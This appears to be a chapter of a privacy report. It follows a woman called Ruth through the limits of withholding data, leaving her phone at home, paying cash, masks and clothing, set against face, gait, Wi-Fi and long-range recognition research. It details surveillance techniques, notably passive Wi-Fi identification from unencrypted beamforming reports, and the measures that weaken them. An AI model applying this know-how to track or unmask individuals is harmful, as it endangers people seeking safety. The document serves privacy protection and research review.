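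The researchers make a forecast by fitting both numbers to results from small galleries. A technique that correctly identifies 99% of people in a gallery of 100 and 80% in a gallery of 1,000 should identify about 21% in a gallery of 10,000. They checked the formula against 476 sets of measurements. When they forecast results for populations ten times larger than those measured, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for demographic facts, browser settings and similar data, 4 points for records such as shopping baskets, and 10 points for machine learning systems.

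The forecasts differ greatly between techniques. Software that recognises authors by their writing does well among 100 people, but its accuracy drops quickly once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates. Among all of a country's internet users, it might find only a few people with unusual styles or topics. Language-model agents, such as those Wen and Li (2026) tested in *AGENTDOXX*, also use the facts people mention and search the web for them. An older version of Google's face recognition software has a similar accuracy among 100 people, but its accuracy declines very slowly as the number of people grows. From a single photograph, it would pick the right person out of the world's population 62% of the time. Basic browser settings, such as time zone and installed fonts, would identify 75% of 4 billion devices. *Expanding the attack surface* found a similarly slow decline for location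 and grocery shopping records.

The worldwide face figure is less reliable than the others because it extrapolates from a test on a million faces to a population about 7,500 times larger. When Rocher and colleagues tried forecasts over a thousandfold range, the typical error for machine learning systems was 23 percentage points. Even with errors of that size, the contrast between faces and writing style would remain. The size of the population gives Ruth's pseudonym some protection, at least against software that analyzes only style, but it gives her uncovered face much less.

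### One wanted person among a million

Even an accurate system can flag mostly the wrong people when almost everyone it checks is not the person it is looking for. Suppose police want one person in a city of a million, and software compares every resident's face with the suspect's photo. Its false match rate is 0.1%, or one in every 1,000 comparisons between different people, so it wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,999 innocent residents. If it also flags the suspect, police have a list of about 1,001 people, only one of whom is the person they want.

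Because of the base-rate problem, a system that checks many innocent people to find a few wanted ones can produce more false matches than true ones. Lermen and colleagues make the same point about pseudonymous accounts. If the account's owner is unlikely to be among the candidates, any name the attacker proposes is probably wrong.

A second signal leaves far fewer false matches if it is independent of the face. Suppose police also have a clue about the suspect's phone, with the same false match rate of 0.1%. Of the 1,000 innocent people whose faces matched, about one will also match on the phone (1,000 × 0.001 = 1). That leaves two people, the suspect and one stranger. Each signal provides about 10 bits of information, and picking one person out of a million takes about 20. Police need a few more bits to be confident. Each extra test also makes them more likely to miss the suspect. If each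 signal recognises the right person 90% of the time, both together do so only 81% of the time.

Real signals overlap. If the second signal were the suspect's gait, it would rule out fewer of the people whose faces had matched, because they would tend to share the suspect's sex, age and build, which all affect how a person walks. If one in 20 of them also matched on gait, 50 innocent people would be left instead of one. An identical twin would probably match on face, gait and birth date. Two people who live together share an address and many of their journeys. Narayanan and Shmatikov warn against adding up the bits from separate films because the films' audiences overlap.

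A combination of facts can also be rarer than the separate facts suggest. In 1990, according to Sweeney, the Chicago ZIP code 60602 consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. Many people in Chicago were 40, but being 40 and living in that ZIP code was almost enough to identify someone.

The strictest current systems have false match rates below 0.1%. At the rate in the London rail police trial, scanning a million residents would produce about two false matches. But the example has only one wanted person, and a watchlist of 100 names gives a system 100 times as many opportunities for error.

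### What withholding one fact achieves

How much it helps to withhold a fact depends on how many more bits the observer has than are needed to identify the person. Ruth's sex provides 1 bit, so hiding it only doubles the number of candidates. The day of the month she was born provides about 5 bits, so hiding it multiplies that number by about 30. Golle calculated the effect for Americans whose sex and location are known.

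| What the observer knows of the birth date | Share unique within a ZIP code | Share unique within a county |
|---|---|---|
| Day, month and year | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| Month and year | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Year only | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most people are unique by ZIP code, sex and full date of birth, but not if they leave out the day. If they leave out the month as well, the typical American under 50 shares a ZIP code, sex and birth year with about 200 people. Golle points out that people can often lie about the day and month without consequences. In 2000, people willing to lie about more could hide best by claiming to be a 21-year-old man from Camp Pendleton, a military base in California, because they would share that description with 4,099 others.

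Withholding facts achieves very little against an observer who has more than enough to identify someone. In the phone records that Farzanehfar and colleagues studied, four points singled out 98% of a million people, three points 93% and two points 69%. Someone who hid two of the four points would therefore still be unique more often than not. Hiding one of 15 demographic attributes hardly matters.

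Between these extremes, the shape of the data determines whether protection grows gradually or all at once. Rocher and colleagues found that when the data's distribution has a thin tail, a small change in entropy can move the rate of correct identification among the world's population from almost 0 to almost 100%. Withholding facts then has little effect until enough are withheld to lower the risk sharply, much as the pessimists expect. When the tail is heavy, each bit withheld lowers the risk slightly, as the gradual view predicts. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* reports a result between these two patterns. Software matched about 95% of adults across two sets of activity records when it also had a range of demographic facts. With only age and sex besides the activity data, it matched 32%, a large drop that still leaves a substantial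 risk.

A system's mistakes can harm other people and still leave its target exposed. When software takes another woman for Ruth, police may stop that woman or a shop may turn her away, while Ruth's face stays in the gallery. In the city of a million, each of the thousand innocent people who match may be questioned while the search for the suspect continues. Rocher and colleagues observe that even 99% correctness leaves 1% of people misidentified, and they may belong to the same group every time. Doubt about a match does not necessarily help its target either. An employer who thinks it 77% likely that a medical record is John Doe's may decide not to promote him, and if the record belongs to someone else, he has lost the promotion because of a stranger's failed treatment.

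## Leaving devices at home and paying in cash

When Ruth leaves her phone at home, she withholds unusually revealing data, because four places and times are enough to single out most phone users. A phone that is switched on stays in contact with nearby masts, and the network operator logs which ones. Apps may record its position more precisely and pass it on to advertising companies. If Ruth goes out without her phone, these records will show that it stayed at her address but not where she went.

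Many other records don't depend on the phone. Brunton and Nissenbaum describe several from an imaginary city dweller's day. Her subway pass logs her entry to the station, a radio badge logs her arrival at work, and spikes in her electricity use show when she is up and making coffee. Ruth has to deal with each kind of record separately.

| Precaution | Records that stop | Records that continue |
|---|---|---|
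| Leaving the phone at home | Mast, app and advertising records of her movements | Number-plate reads, the car's own data, transit cards, street and doorbell cameras |
| Leaving the car at home too | Plate reads, toll charges, the car's location data | Transit cards, cameras, other people's devices |
| Paying in cash | The bank's record of the shop, time and amount | Cash withdrawals, store cameras, the till's list of goods |
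| Not using a loyalty account | A purchase history under her name | Store cameras, the till's list of goods |

### Cars, cameras and transit cards

If Ruth drives, her number plate can reveal much of what her phone would have. A number-plate reader photographs each passing car, turns the plate into text and stores it with the time and place. Flock Safety, an American company that runs a network of these cameras, said in 2025 that it operated in more than 5,000 communities and read plates more than 20 billion times a month. Police forces can search one another's cameras through the network. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that an officer in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras, many of them in other states, for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety.

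A violent former partner can't normally search such a network unless he is a police officer. The Wichita Eagle reported in 2024 that the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, had used Flock's cameras more than 200 times to follow his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend.

Many new cars also have their own mobile connection, which keeps working when the driver's phone is at home. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of recording some drivers' precise location as often as every three seconds and selling data about them without proper consent. Some of the data reached insurers. The Commission's order, which became final a year later, bars the company from passing such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. In December 2024, Der Spiegel reported that a Volkswagen subsidiary had left data from about 800,000 electric cars exposed online, including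 precise positions for some 460,000.

Ruth avoids all of this on foot, but she still passes cameras that belong to councils, shops and householders. Nobody watches most of the footage unless they have a reason to look for her, so her privacy depends largely on how easily an investigator can gather it from many owners. Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, announced in October 2025 that police would be able to request its customers' footage through Flock's software. The two companies dropped the plan in February 2026 after public criticism.

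Ruth's journeys on public transport can be traced to her if she registers her travel card or taps in with a bank card. Transport for London keeps the journeys made with an Oyster card for eight weeks before it separates them from the card. An unregistered card bought with cash carries no name, but all its journeys share one card number, so someone who knows a few of Ruth's trips could identify the card and see the rest. If she buys a new card from time to time, her earlier and later journeys won't share a number. New York stopped selling its MetroCard at the end of 2025, and passengers there now tap in with a bank card, a phone or a reloadable card that they can still buy with cash.

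Ruth should also check her keys for a Bluetooth tracker. The tracker has no internet connection, but strangers' phones pick up its signal and pass on its position so that the owner can find it. Anyone who can open the owner's account can then see where the keys went.

### Recognition by Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi can detect a person who carries no device. The human body absorbs and scatters radio waves, so someone walking between a router and a laptop changes the signal the laptop receives. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) showed that these changes can be distinctive enough to recognise the person.

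Their method exploits beamforming, a feature introduced with Wi-Fi 5. A router with several antennas can concentrate its signal in the direction of a particular laptop or phone, but it first has to learn how the signal travels to that device. Recognition then works as follows:

1. The router announces a test and sends a signal whose exact form the device already knows.
2. The device compares what it received with what the router sent. The difference reflects the walls, the furniture and anybody in the way.
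3. The device compresses its measurements into a list of angles and broadcasts them back to the router without encryption.
4. An observer's device somewhere in range records these reports. It needs neither the network's password nor special hardware, since ordinary Wi-Fi cards can listen in.
5. A neural network compares the sequence of reports with earlier sequences from people it has learned to recognise, and picks the person who fits best.

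Most earlier research used channel state information, the raw measurements from which a device calculates its report. According to figures that Todt and colleagues cite, software can extract these measurements from fewer than 6% of the Wi-Fi devices in use, while more than half supported beamforming feedback in 2023. Earlier experiments were also small. Only one of the two dozen systems the researchers compare tried to tell more than 50 people apart.

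In November 2024, researchers recorded 197 people from a student panel in Karlsruhe, aged 23 on average. The participants carried no device for the system to detect. Each walked across a room 40 times at a normal pace. They also walked with a backpack, with a crate of bottles, through a turnstile and at a faster pace. Four receivers, one of them in the neighbouring room, recorded the walks. Technical faults spoiled some recordings, so the main result is based on 161 people.

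After training on 80% of the normal walks, the network identified the right person in 99.5% of the rest. A random guess would have been right 0.6% of the time. An average walk produced only about 40 reports, and deleting many of them made little difference, so routers that requested reports less often would offer little protection. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the network trained on only eight walks per person. It could recognise people carrying a backpack or a crate after training only on their normal walks, though it was slightly less accurate when they hurried or passed through the turnstile.

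Todt and colleagues expected the raw measurements to work better than the compressed reports, but the raw measurements gave only 82.4% accuracy among 170 people. They suggest that compression may remove noise. Because the result was so high, they checked whether the network had merely learned the state of the room during each person's visit. They gave it recordings of the empty room and counted how often its top two guesses included the person who came just before or just after. This happened 2.3% of the time, so the network was not identifying people by the room. The test can't rule out that it relied on shoes or clothing, because participation took no more than an hour and each person presumably wore the same outfit in the training and testing data.

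### Strangers, crowds and other rooms

Three features of the experiment made recognition easier than it would be in a café. The test was closed-set, meaning it included only people the network had been trained to recognise, and no strangers. The researchers chose this design to match earlier studies and say they can't tell how the system would handle strangers. They also asked participants not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heeled shoes, which might have hidden their gait. Finally, each person crossed the room without a crowd around them.

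Crowds seem to be a serious obstacle to identifying people by their gait from WiFi signals, at least with cheap equipment. Custance, Khan and Parkinson (2026), in *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification*, tested low-cost sensors with one to ten people present. The best of six methods for separating one person's effect on the signal from another's reached 56% accuracy. Because all six had similar trouble, the paper attributes the problem more to the sensors than to the algorithms, so it doesn't settle what better equipment could do.

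Moving the equipment lowers accuracy even with one person in the room. When Todt and colleagues trained their network on one receiver and tested it on another, accuracy was below 5% for most pairs and just over 25% for the best pair, whose receivers stood in the same spot at different heights. The network had apparently learned how each person disturbs the signal along one particular path, which is much less useful than learning to recognize their walk anywhere.

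In *XGait*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether recognition still works in other rooms. They used channel state information to record 27 people in a laboratory, a home and a meeting room. Within the home, recognition was almost perfect when the training data included people taking the same routes. On a new route through the same home, one model identified the right person out of 19 only 38.9% of the time. In a different room, accuracy among ten people fell almost to chance.

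Recognition recovered sharply, though, once the network had 2% of the data from the new room, or roughly five of the 250 or so walks each person had taken there. An observer therefore can't reuse a model of Ruth's walk from one café in the next, but may need only a few labelled examples to start again. Changing clothes also hindered recognition when Xu and colleagues recorded six people in different outfits over a week. Wi-Fi recognition suffered much more than recognition by sound waves, partly because fabrics absorb and scatter radio signals differently.

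Systems that recognise only what someone is doing work better in new places. In *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing Through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight people performed 12 activities, such as squatting, jumping and walking. The system identified the activity 90% of the time, and about 87% of the time in a new room. It subtracts reflections from walls and furniture and keeps those from the body. This method might also help identify people, but the study did not test that, and features that help a system recognise squatting in anyone may not distinguish Ruth from her neighbour. *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 papers and still calls performance with new people, devices and rooms an unresolved challenge.

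Some observers can get their labelled examples from Ruth's own phone. Todt and colleagues describe a scenario in which an oppressive state monitors the Wi-Fi of a café on the way to a protest. On ordinary days, a passer-by's phone broadcasts a hardware address, which the state uses to label the way she disturbs the signal. On the day of the protest she leaves her phone at home, as civil rights organisations often advise, but the system still recognises her by that disturbance. Many phones now change their address to prevent tracking, but *Wi-Fi* (2025), a history of the technology, reports that this has not been enough to protect users' privacy.

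If this attack works outside the laboratory, leaving the phone at home on special occasions protects Ruth less than never carrying it past that router. The attack would work best where the same few people come and go, such as a small office. It poses less of a threat on a busy street, where the system would have to pick her out of a crowd of strangers. Todt told Dumé (2025), in *Is your WiFi spying on you?*, that police and criminals have much simpler tools, such as security cameras and video doorbells. Routers worry Todt in particular because they are everywhere and nobody suspects them.

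### Safeguards in the Wi-Fi standards

The IEEE 802.11 Working Group, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, published amendment 802.11bf on 26 September 2025, making sensing an official function of Wi-Fi. Todt and colleagues had complained that the plans for it contained no privacy protections. Tomasin, Volpato and Centenaro (2026), in *Towards Lawful ISAC in Cellular Networks*, credit the finished standard with two protections, device addresses that change and secure session keys, but find that these only stop outsiders from exploiting the sensing traffic. The owner of the network can still use it for surveillance. If Ruth is worried about the café itself, she still has to rely on the café not to do so.

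BFId works without the new standard because it uses ordinary beamforming reports, which devices still send unencrypted in Wi-Fi 5, 6 and 7, as Zhang and colleagues note. A separate privacy amendment, 802.11bi, followed on 23 October 2026. According to *Wi-Fi*, it encrypts messages that a device and a router exchange when the device joins a network, because their details can serve as a fingerprint. This helps people who carry phones but does little for someone whose body disturbs the signal between a router and a laptop that has already joined the network.

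Todt and colleagues suggest encrypting the beamforming reports too. An eavesdropper would then at least need the network's credentials, but new devices might be incompatible with old ones. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes that devices add random noise to their reports, calibrated to obscure people's movements without spoiling the connection. Todt and colleagues warn that inaccurate reports can misdirect the router's beam and cause data loss. Neither remedy would reach the millions of devices already in use unless their makers updated them.

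Mobile phone networks may be the next to sense people this way. The bodies that set cellular standards are working on sensing for the coming 6G networks, and Tomasin and colleagues list "people without a device" among its possible targets. A phone company could run the same kind of sensing across a whole country, whereas a café's router covers only a room or two. The early requirements specify positions accurate to within ten metres, which would show that somebody was in a street without showing who. But the company would also know which phones were nearby, and Tomasin and colleagues expect that combining this with the sensing data could identify people. Ruth's phone company could then follow her movements even when she left her phone at home.

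### What cash hides

When Ruth pays by card, her bank records where she shopped, when and how much she spent. *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015, in *Science*) measured how distinctive such records are. It used three months of card transactions by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops, without names or card numbers. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of the people, and knowing roughly how much they had spent made this easier. Women were easier to single out than men, and people with high incomes were easier to single out than people with low incomes.

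In a comment in Science the following year, Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer disputed the researchers' conclusion, arguing that well-established methods can anonymise such data, for example by blurring records until each one matches several others. They demonstrated this on an artificial dataset. De Montjoye and Pentland replied that the dataset looked nothing like real card records, which contain so much detail about each person that these methods either fail or make the data useless. Even if they are right, an observer still has to learn of roughly four purchases from another source to identify someone.

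This dispute matters for companies that want to share card data without names, but it doesn't affect what Ruth's bank knows, because the bank already has her name. Paying in cash keeps a purchase out of both the bank's records and the shared data, but it protects only that purchase. If she pays by card for groceries and in cash at a clinic's pharmacy, her card record may still single her out, but it won't include the pharmacy.

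A loyalty card, a phone number given for a discount or an emailed receipt links a cash purchase to the shopper's name. If she uses none of these, a member of staff could still check the video to see who bought a pregnancy test at 10.42, but the purchase would not automatically appear in a marketing profile. This is a real gain against data brokers that buy purchase histories in bulk.

Withdrawing cash also leaves a trace. Ruth's bank logs the time, place and amount of each withdrawal, and the cash machine usually has a camera. If she takes out sixty pounds next door to the clinic just before her appointment, the bank has a record of where she was. Withdrawing a larger sum near home once a fortnight reveals much less. Very large sums attract attention, however. American banks, for example, must report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars to the government.

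Every banknote has a serial number, which the machines that sort notes for banks can read. But to link a note to Ruth's shopping, someone would have to record its number when she withdrew it and when the shop paid it in, and establish that nobody else had spent it in between. Police have done something similar with ransom money. In 1934 an attendant at a New York petrol station distrusted a ten-dollar gold certificate and wrote the customer's number plate on it. A bank found the certificate's serial number on the list of ransom notes from the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby son, and police traced the plate to Bruno Hauptmann, whom a jury later convicted of the murder. There is no public evidence that anyone tracks ordinary shoppers' banknotes this way. It would become practical if cash machines and tills routinely recorded serial numbers and their operators pooled the records.

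A more immediate difficulty is finding shops that accept cash. No federal law in the United States requires private businesses to accept it, but Massachusetts, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Colorado require most retailers to, as do some cities, including New York, Philadelphia and San Francisco. In Britain, shops can decide for themselves. Norway strengthened customers' right to pay in cash in October 2024. Since January 2026, larger Australian sellers of groceries and fuel have had to accept cash for purchases of up to 500 Australian dollars between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m. These rules are mainly meant to protect people who have no bank account or can't manage digital payments. As a side effect, they preserve a private way to pay, though in Australia only for groceries and fuel.

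### When absence attracts attention

Janet Vertesi, a sociologist at Princeton University, described in Time magazine in 2014 how she had tried to keep her pregnancy secret from marketers, who pay far more for data about pregnant women than about most other people. She read about babies online only through Tor, a browser that hides where its user is connecting from, and bought what she could in shops with cash. For the rest, she opened an Amazon account under a new email address, paid with gift cards she had bought with cash, and had the parcels sent to a locker. She also asked her family and friends not to mention the pregnancy online. When an uncle congratulated her in a Facebook message, she deleted it and removed him from her contacts.

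To pay for a pushchair, Vertesi's husband went to buy about 500 dollars' worth of gift cards with cash. According to a notice in the shop, it could limit purchases of prepaid cards and had to report excessive transactions to the authorities. Vertesi concluded that the steps she had taken to avoid advertising, viewed together, looked like criminal behaviour. This is one person's account, and she could not inspect the marketers' files to see how well she had hidden, but it is the kind of case Barocas and Levy warned about.

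Police have treated leaving a phone behind as suspicious in at least one well-documented case. In 2007, German officers arrested the sociologist Andrej Holm on suspicion of belonging to a militant group that had carried out arson attacks. Part of the case against him was that he had gone to meet another suspect without his mobile phone, which investigators regarded as conspiratorial. Holm spent about three weeks in custody. Germany's Federal Court of Justice cancelled the arrest warrant a few months after the arrest because the evidence was too weak, and prosecutors eventually dropped the investigation.

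A switched-off phone also featured in the prosecution of Bryan Kohberger, who pleaded guilty in July 2025 to murdering four students in Idaho. According to the police affidavit, his phone stopped contacting the network at about 2.47 a.m. on the night of the killings and reconnected at 4.48. The officer who wrote the affidavit considered this consistent with an attempt by Kohberger to hide his location. During that gap, cameras filmed a white car like his near the victims' house. The gap could hardly have identified him on its own, since phones lose contact every night because of flat batteries and poor reception, but it became useful once police had other reasons to investigate him.

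The two cases suggest that leaving a phone at home, switched on, is less conspicuous than switching it off on the way somewhere, because switching it off leaves a record of when and where that happened, while a phone left on at home just appears to have stayed in. Neither would help much under a government that looks for people who withdraw. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from the Chinese region of Xinjiang for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that the authorities there considered it suspicious to avoid one's neighbours or to avoid using one's own front door.

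A habit attracts less attention when more people share it. Cash still accounted for 52% of in-person payments in the euro area in 2024, according to the European Central Bank, and for about 14% of all consumer payments in the United States, according to the Federal Reserve. Paying for bread in coins therefore reveals almost nothing about a customer. Buying 500 dollars' worth of gift cards with banknotes is much rarer, and fraudsters and money launderers also do it. This supports EFF's view that precautions are safer when many people take them, but cash could also become more conspicuous each year as fewer people use it.

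### The price of abstaining

Shoppers who refuse to join supermarket loyalty schemes pay more for some products. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined these schemes in 2024 and found that members saved an average of 17% to 25% on products with a special loyalty price. A shopper could get the discount with a card registered in a false name, but the shop would still have a history of everything bought with it. If she ever used it with her bank card, the shop could connect that history to her.

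Other inconveniences are harder to avoid because the alternative has disappeared. Brunton and Nissenbaum mention long waits in the cash lanes at toll booths. Many toll roads have since closed those lanes, and their operators photograph the number plate and send the bill to the car's owner. Ryanair, Europe's largest airline by passenger numbers, stopped issuing ordinary paper boarding passes in November 2025 and now expects passengers to show a digital pass on their phones. Passengers can still get help at the airport if a phone is lost or its battery dies.

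Paying only in cash for years, unlike doing so for a day, can make it harder to borrow or rent. Lenders judge applicants largely by their records of borrowing and repayment, so someone who has always paid in cash may look like a poor risk when she applies for a mortgage. A landlord may want to see bank statements. Ruth can avoid most of these problems by using cash and leaving her devices at home only for the errands that matter to her. A woman hiding from a violent partner may have to do both for much longer, and she may also have left home with little money and need to rent somewhere new quickly.

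## Hiding the face and changing clothes or gait

When Ruth walks through town without her phone, she still passes cameras, and she relies on her cap and mask to hide her face from them. Researchers know a good deal about masks in particular, because the Covid pandemic forced the makers of face recognition software to cope with them.

### Masks, sunglasses and caps

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face recognition. In July 2020, NIST reported results for 89 commercial algorithms from before the pandemic, tested on masked faces. Even the best had error rates between 5% and 50% when they compared a masked face with an unmasked photo of the same person.

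Four months later, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) added 65 newer algorithms in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*. They digitally drew masks on photos of travellers at the US border and had each algorithm compare these with photos from earlier immigration applications. The threshold allowed at most one false match in 100,000 comparisons between different people. At that threshold, the most accurate algorithms failed to recognise 0.3% of bare-faced travellers and about 5% of those with the largest mask, which covered about 70% of the face. Other algorithms that were good with bare faces failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones.

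Masks worn higher on the face cause more failures. For the median new algorithm, a mask that left the nose uncovered multiplied failures by about 6, and one that reached almost to the eyes multiplied them by about 30. Many algorithms also had more trouble with black and red masks than with white and light blue ones, but Ngan and colleagues could not explain why. They say software could compensate by detecting the mask and then comparing only the area around the eyes.

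These travellers were mostly looking at the camera, and the software only had to confirm who they were, which is easier than searching a gallery. Results varied more with real masks when the US Department of Homeland Security tested 60 systems on 582 volunteers in autumn 2020. According to ExecutiveGov's *Facial Recognition*, the best system identified 96% of people in masks, while the median system identified 77%. All these figures are six years old. NIST kept its mask test open to new entries, and Neurotechnology, one of the competing companies, counts 263 of them in *FRTE Face Masks Effects*. Today's best software probably fails on fewer than one masked face in 20, but Ruth can't tell whether a particular shop has bought it.

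Ngan and colleagues did not test sunglasses. *Disguised Faces in the Wild* (Kushwaha, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition that used internet photos of people in sunglasses, hats, false beards and heavy make-up. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the best entry still recognised roughly four in five of the disguised people. Sunglasses probably help more when worn with a mask, since they cover the part of the face that the mask leaves visible. A cap's brim hides the face best from cameras mounted above head height and hides very little of it from a camera at eye level, such as a video doorbell.

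Blurred, badly angled pictures once protected even people who wore no disguise, but much of that protection has gone. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) tested the best face recognition software from 2015 and from 2024 on the same videos of moving people, allowing both the same number of false alarms in each setting.

| Setting | People in the gallery | Missed by the best software of 2015 | Missed by the best software of 2024 |
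|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space, some old cameras | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| News footage | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The test did not include disguises, so it doesn't measure how many of these people a mask would have hidden. But it shows that people with uncovered faces can no longer rely on a camera's mediocre quality to avoid being recognized.

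Covering up can also attract attention, as Barocas and Levy would expect. In January 2019, a man in Romford, east London, pulled his jumper over his chin as he approached a police trial of live face recognition. Officers stopped him, photographed him anyway, and fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour after he objected. In August 2024, Nassau County, New York, made it an offence to wear a mask in public to hide one's identity, with exceptions for health and religion.

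### How software recognises a body

A mask leaves the rest of Ruth in view. Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, and whole-body recognition also uses their build and general appearance. Both work in roughly the same way:

1. A detector finds the person in each frame of a video, and a tracker links the frames so that the software doesn't mix her up with someone who crosses in front of her.
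2. The software simplifies each frame. It may keep only a silhouette, which is a black-and-white cut-out of the body, or a skeleton, which is a set of joint positions. Many newer systems keep the colour picture and use a large neural network, already trained on other images, to extract features from it.
3. Another network summarises the frames over time. The system in *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) takes 30 silhouettes of 64 by 44 pixels, about a second of ordinary video. It cuts the body into horizontal bands and describes each band separately.
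4. The software compares the result with its gallery, as face recognition does.

Clothes interfere mainly with the second step. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *MHRGait* that a silhouette shows movement only through changes in a person's outline, which a coat or bag also changes. A skeleton leaves out the coat, but it reduces the body to a few points and misses much of what the hands and feet do. The software also has to guess where the joints are under the coat.

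Systems that used colour pictures relied on the clothes themselves. In tests on CCPG, a dataset of 200 people filmed in several outfits, a 2021 system called PSTA picked the right person 84.5% of the time when people had changed only their bags, but 42.2% of the time when they had changed their whole outfit.

In *BarbieGait*, Cai, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how well systems that use silhouettes recognise people in thicker clothes. They filmed 521 people walking, copied each person's build and movements onto a virtual figure, and dressed every figure in 100 outfits. The systems had to match these figures to a gallery showing them in the thinnest clothes. As the outfits became thicker, the accuracy of one leading system fell from 85.4% to 47.9%, and that of the researchers' own best silhouette system fell from 90.7% to 68.5%.

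Much of the difficulty was in separating the person from the background. When Cai and colleagues gave the first system perfect outlines from the animation software, it was right 91.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% on average for outlines extracted from the images. A thick coat may therefore protect people less as outline extraction improves. But the virtual figures moved the same way whatever they wore, while a real person may walk differently in a heavy coat or high heels.

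Systems can tell people apart by their silhouettes in fairly large groups if the people don't change clothes. Huang and colleagues' system was right 80.8% of the time among 6,000 people filmed by public cameras, and 75.8% of the time among 1,000 supermarket customers. Cai and colleagues point out that clothing varies little in both datasets. The same system was right 41.5% of the time on CCGR-MINI, a dataset with many combinations of clothes, bags and camera angles, and 29.6% of the time on night-time videos from another dataset.

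### Predicting the same person in another outfit

Most researchers have tried to make recognition software ignore clothes. *Identity World Model* (Ye, Narayan and Patel, 2026) instead presents IDWorld, a system that predicts how a person would appear to recognition software if they were wearing a standard outfit or facing another way.

During training, IDWorld uses an image editor to redraw people in plain grey clothes, from the side, and from behind. It adds a silhouette and a close-up of the head, and trains a separate recogniser on each of these five kinds of picture. IDWorld then learns to predict, directly from the original video, the numbers that each recogniser would compute partway through. When in use, it doesn't have to draw the grey outfit, so it takes 5.9 milliseconds per frame instead of 67.1.

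When IDWorld compares two videos, it weights its predictions according to how the videos seem to differ. If the person seems to have changed clothes, the silhouette and the grey outfit count for more. If one camera was much higher than the other or filmed from a different direction, the side and back views count for more.

IDWorld reached 92.3% rank-1 accuracy on CCPG when people had changed their whole outfit. On CCGR-MINI, which has 970 people and 33 camera angles, it reached 89.2%. The best earlier systems were within three points of both results, so most of the progress since silhouette-based systems came from the large image networks that IDWorld also builds on. Researchers set some people in each dataset aside for training, so the galleries held 100 people for CCPG and 399 for CCGR-MINI.

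Accuracy is much lower on videos from a dataset the system did not train on. Ye and colleagues trained IDWorld and BiggerGait, a strong system from 2025, on CCGR-MINI and tested both on CCPG. The table compares the resulting accuracy with their accuracy after training on CCPG.

| What the person changed | BiggerGait, trained on CCPG | BiggerGait, trained elsewhere | IDWorld, trained on CCPG | IDWorld, trained elsewhere |
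|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | 97.5% | 86.7% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Top | 92.1% | 44.5% | 94.9% | 65.2% |
| Lower garment | 93.7% | 29.5% | 94.0% | 41.2% |
| Whole outfit | 89.8% | 23.2% | 92.3% | 39.4% |

Changing only their trousers hid people from the unprepared systems almost as well as changing all their clothes. Recognition was easier on other unfamiliar datasets. In CASIA-B, an older laboratory dataset, IDWorld recognised 79.2% of people who had put on a coat, and BiggerGait recognised 66.7%. In the CCVID dataset, IDWorld recognised 86.9% of people who had changed clothes, slightly fewer than an earlier system trained on four million images.

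People are harder to recognise when they do more than walk past. Even after training on the same dataset, IDWorld was right only 64.6% of the time on MEVID, in which 33 cameras filmed 158 people who also sat, turned round and passed behind things. Cameras directly overhead also made recognition harder. Without its predictions, the system recognised 40.1% of people from that angle, and the most useful single prediction, the side view, added 5.7 percentage points.

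A change of clothes therefore offers little protection from an observer with plenty of labelled video from the relevant cameras, such as an employer who films the same hundred people every day, but an observer without such video will usually guess wrong. Even so, 39.4% accuracy is far better than the 1% expected from random guessing among 100 people, and an investigator with other clues may need only a shortlist. Wi-Fi recognition also depended on having examples from the right room.

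### At long range and from above

Intelligence agencies want to recognise people whose faces are too far away to see clearly. In November 2021, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year programme called Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR). According to IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025), the programme aims to recognise people from 300 metres or more, and from watchtowers and drones, for purposes that include counterterrorism and border security. Nextgov's *Intel Agencies Seek to Perfect Biometric Recognition from Drones* (2020) reported that the original target for whole-body recognition was to have the right person among the top 20 results 98% of the time.

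*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the resulting systems, FarSight. It scores the face, gait and body shape separately, estimates the image quality of each, and gives more weight to those with better images. The researchers tested it on 424 people filmed from up to a kilometre away or by cameras angled down by up to 50 degrees. Each search covered a gallery of about 880 people.

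In videos where the face was hidden or too blurred to use, the right person was among FarSight's top 20 results 91.0% of the time. Picking 20 names at random would succeed about 2% of the time. Using gait alone, FarSight succeeded 90.6% of the time, and using body shape alone, 79.1%.

FarSight is less reliable when the person may not be in the gallery. Liu and colleagues set a threshold at which only 1% of searches for absent people produced a false alarm. At that threshold, FarSight missed 69.3% of the people in the gallery when it couldn't use their faces, and 44.9% when their faces were visible. It would be useful to an analyst willing to look through 20 candidates for someone in a mask, but an automatic alarm based on it would usually miss that person.

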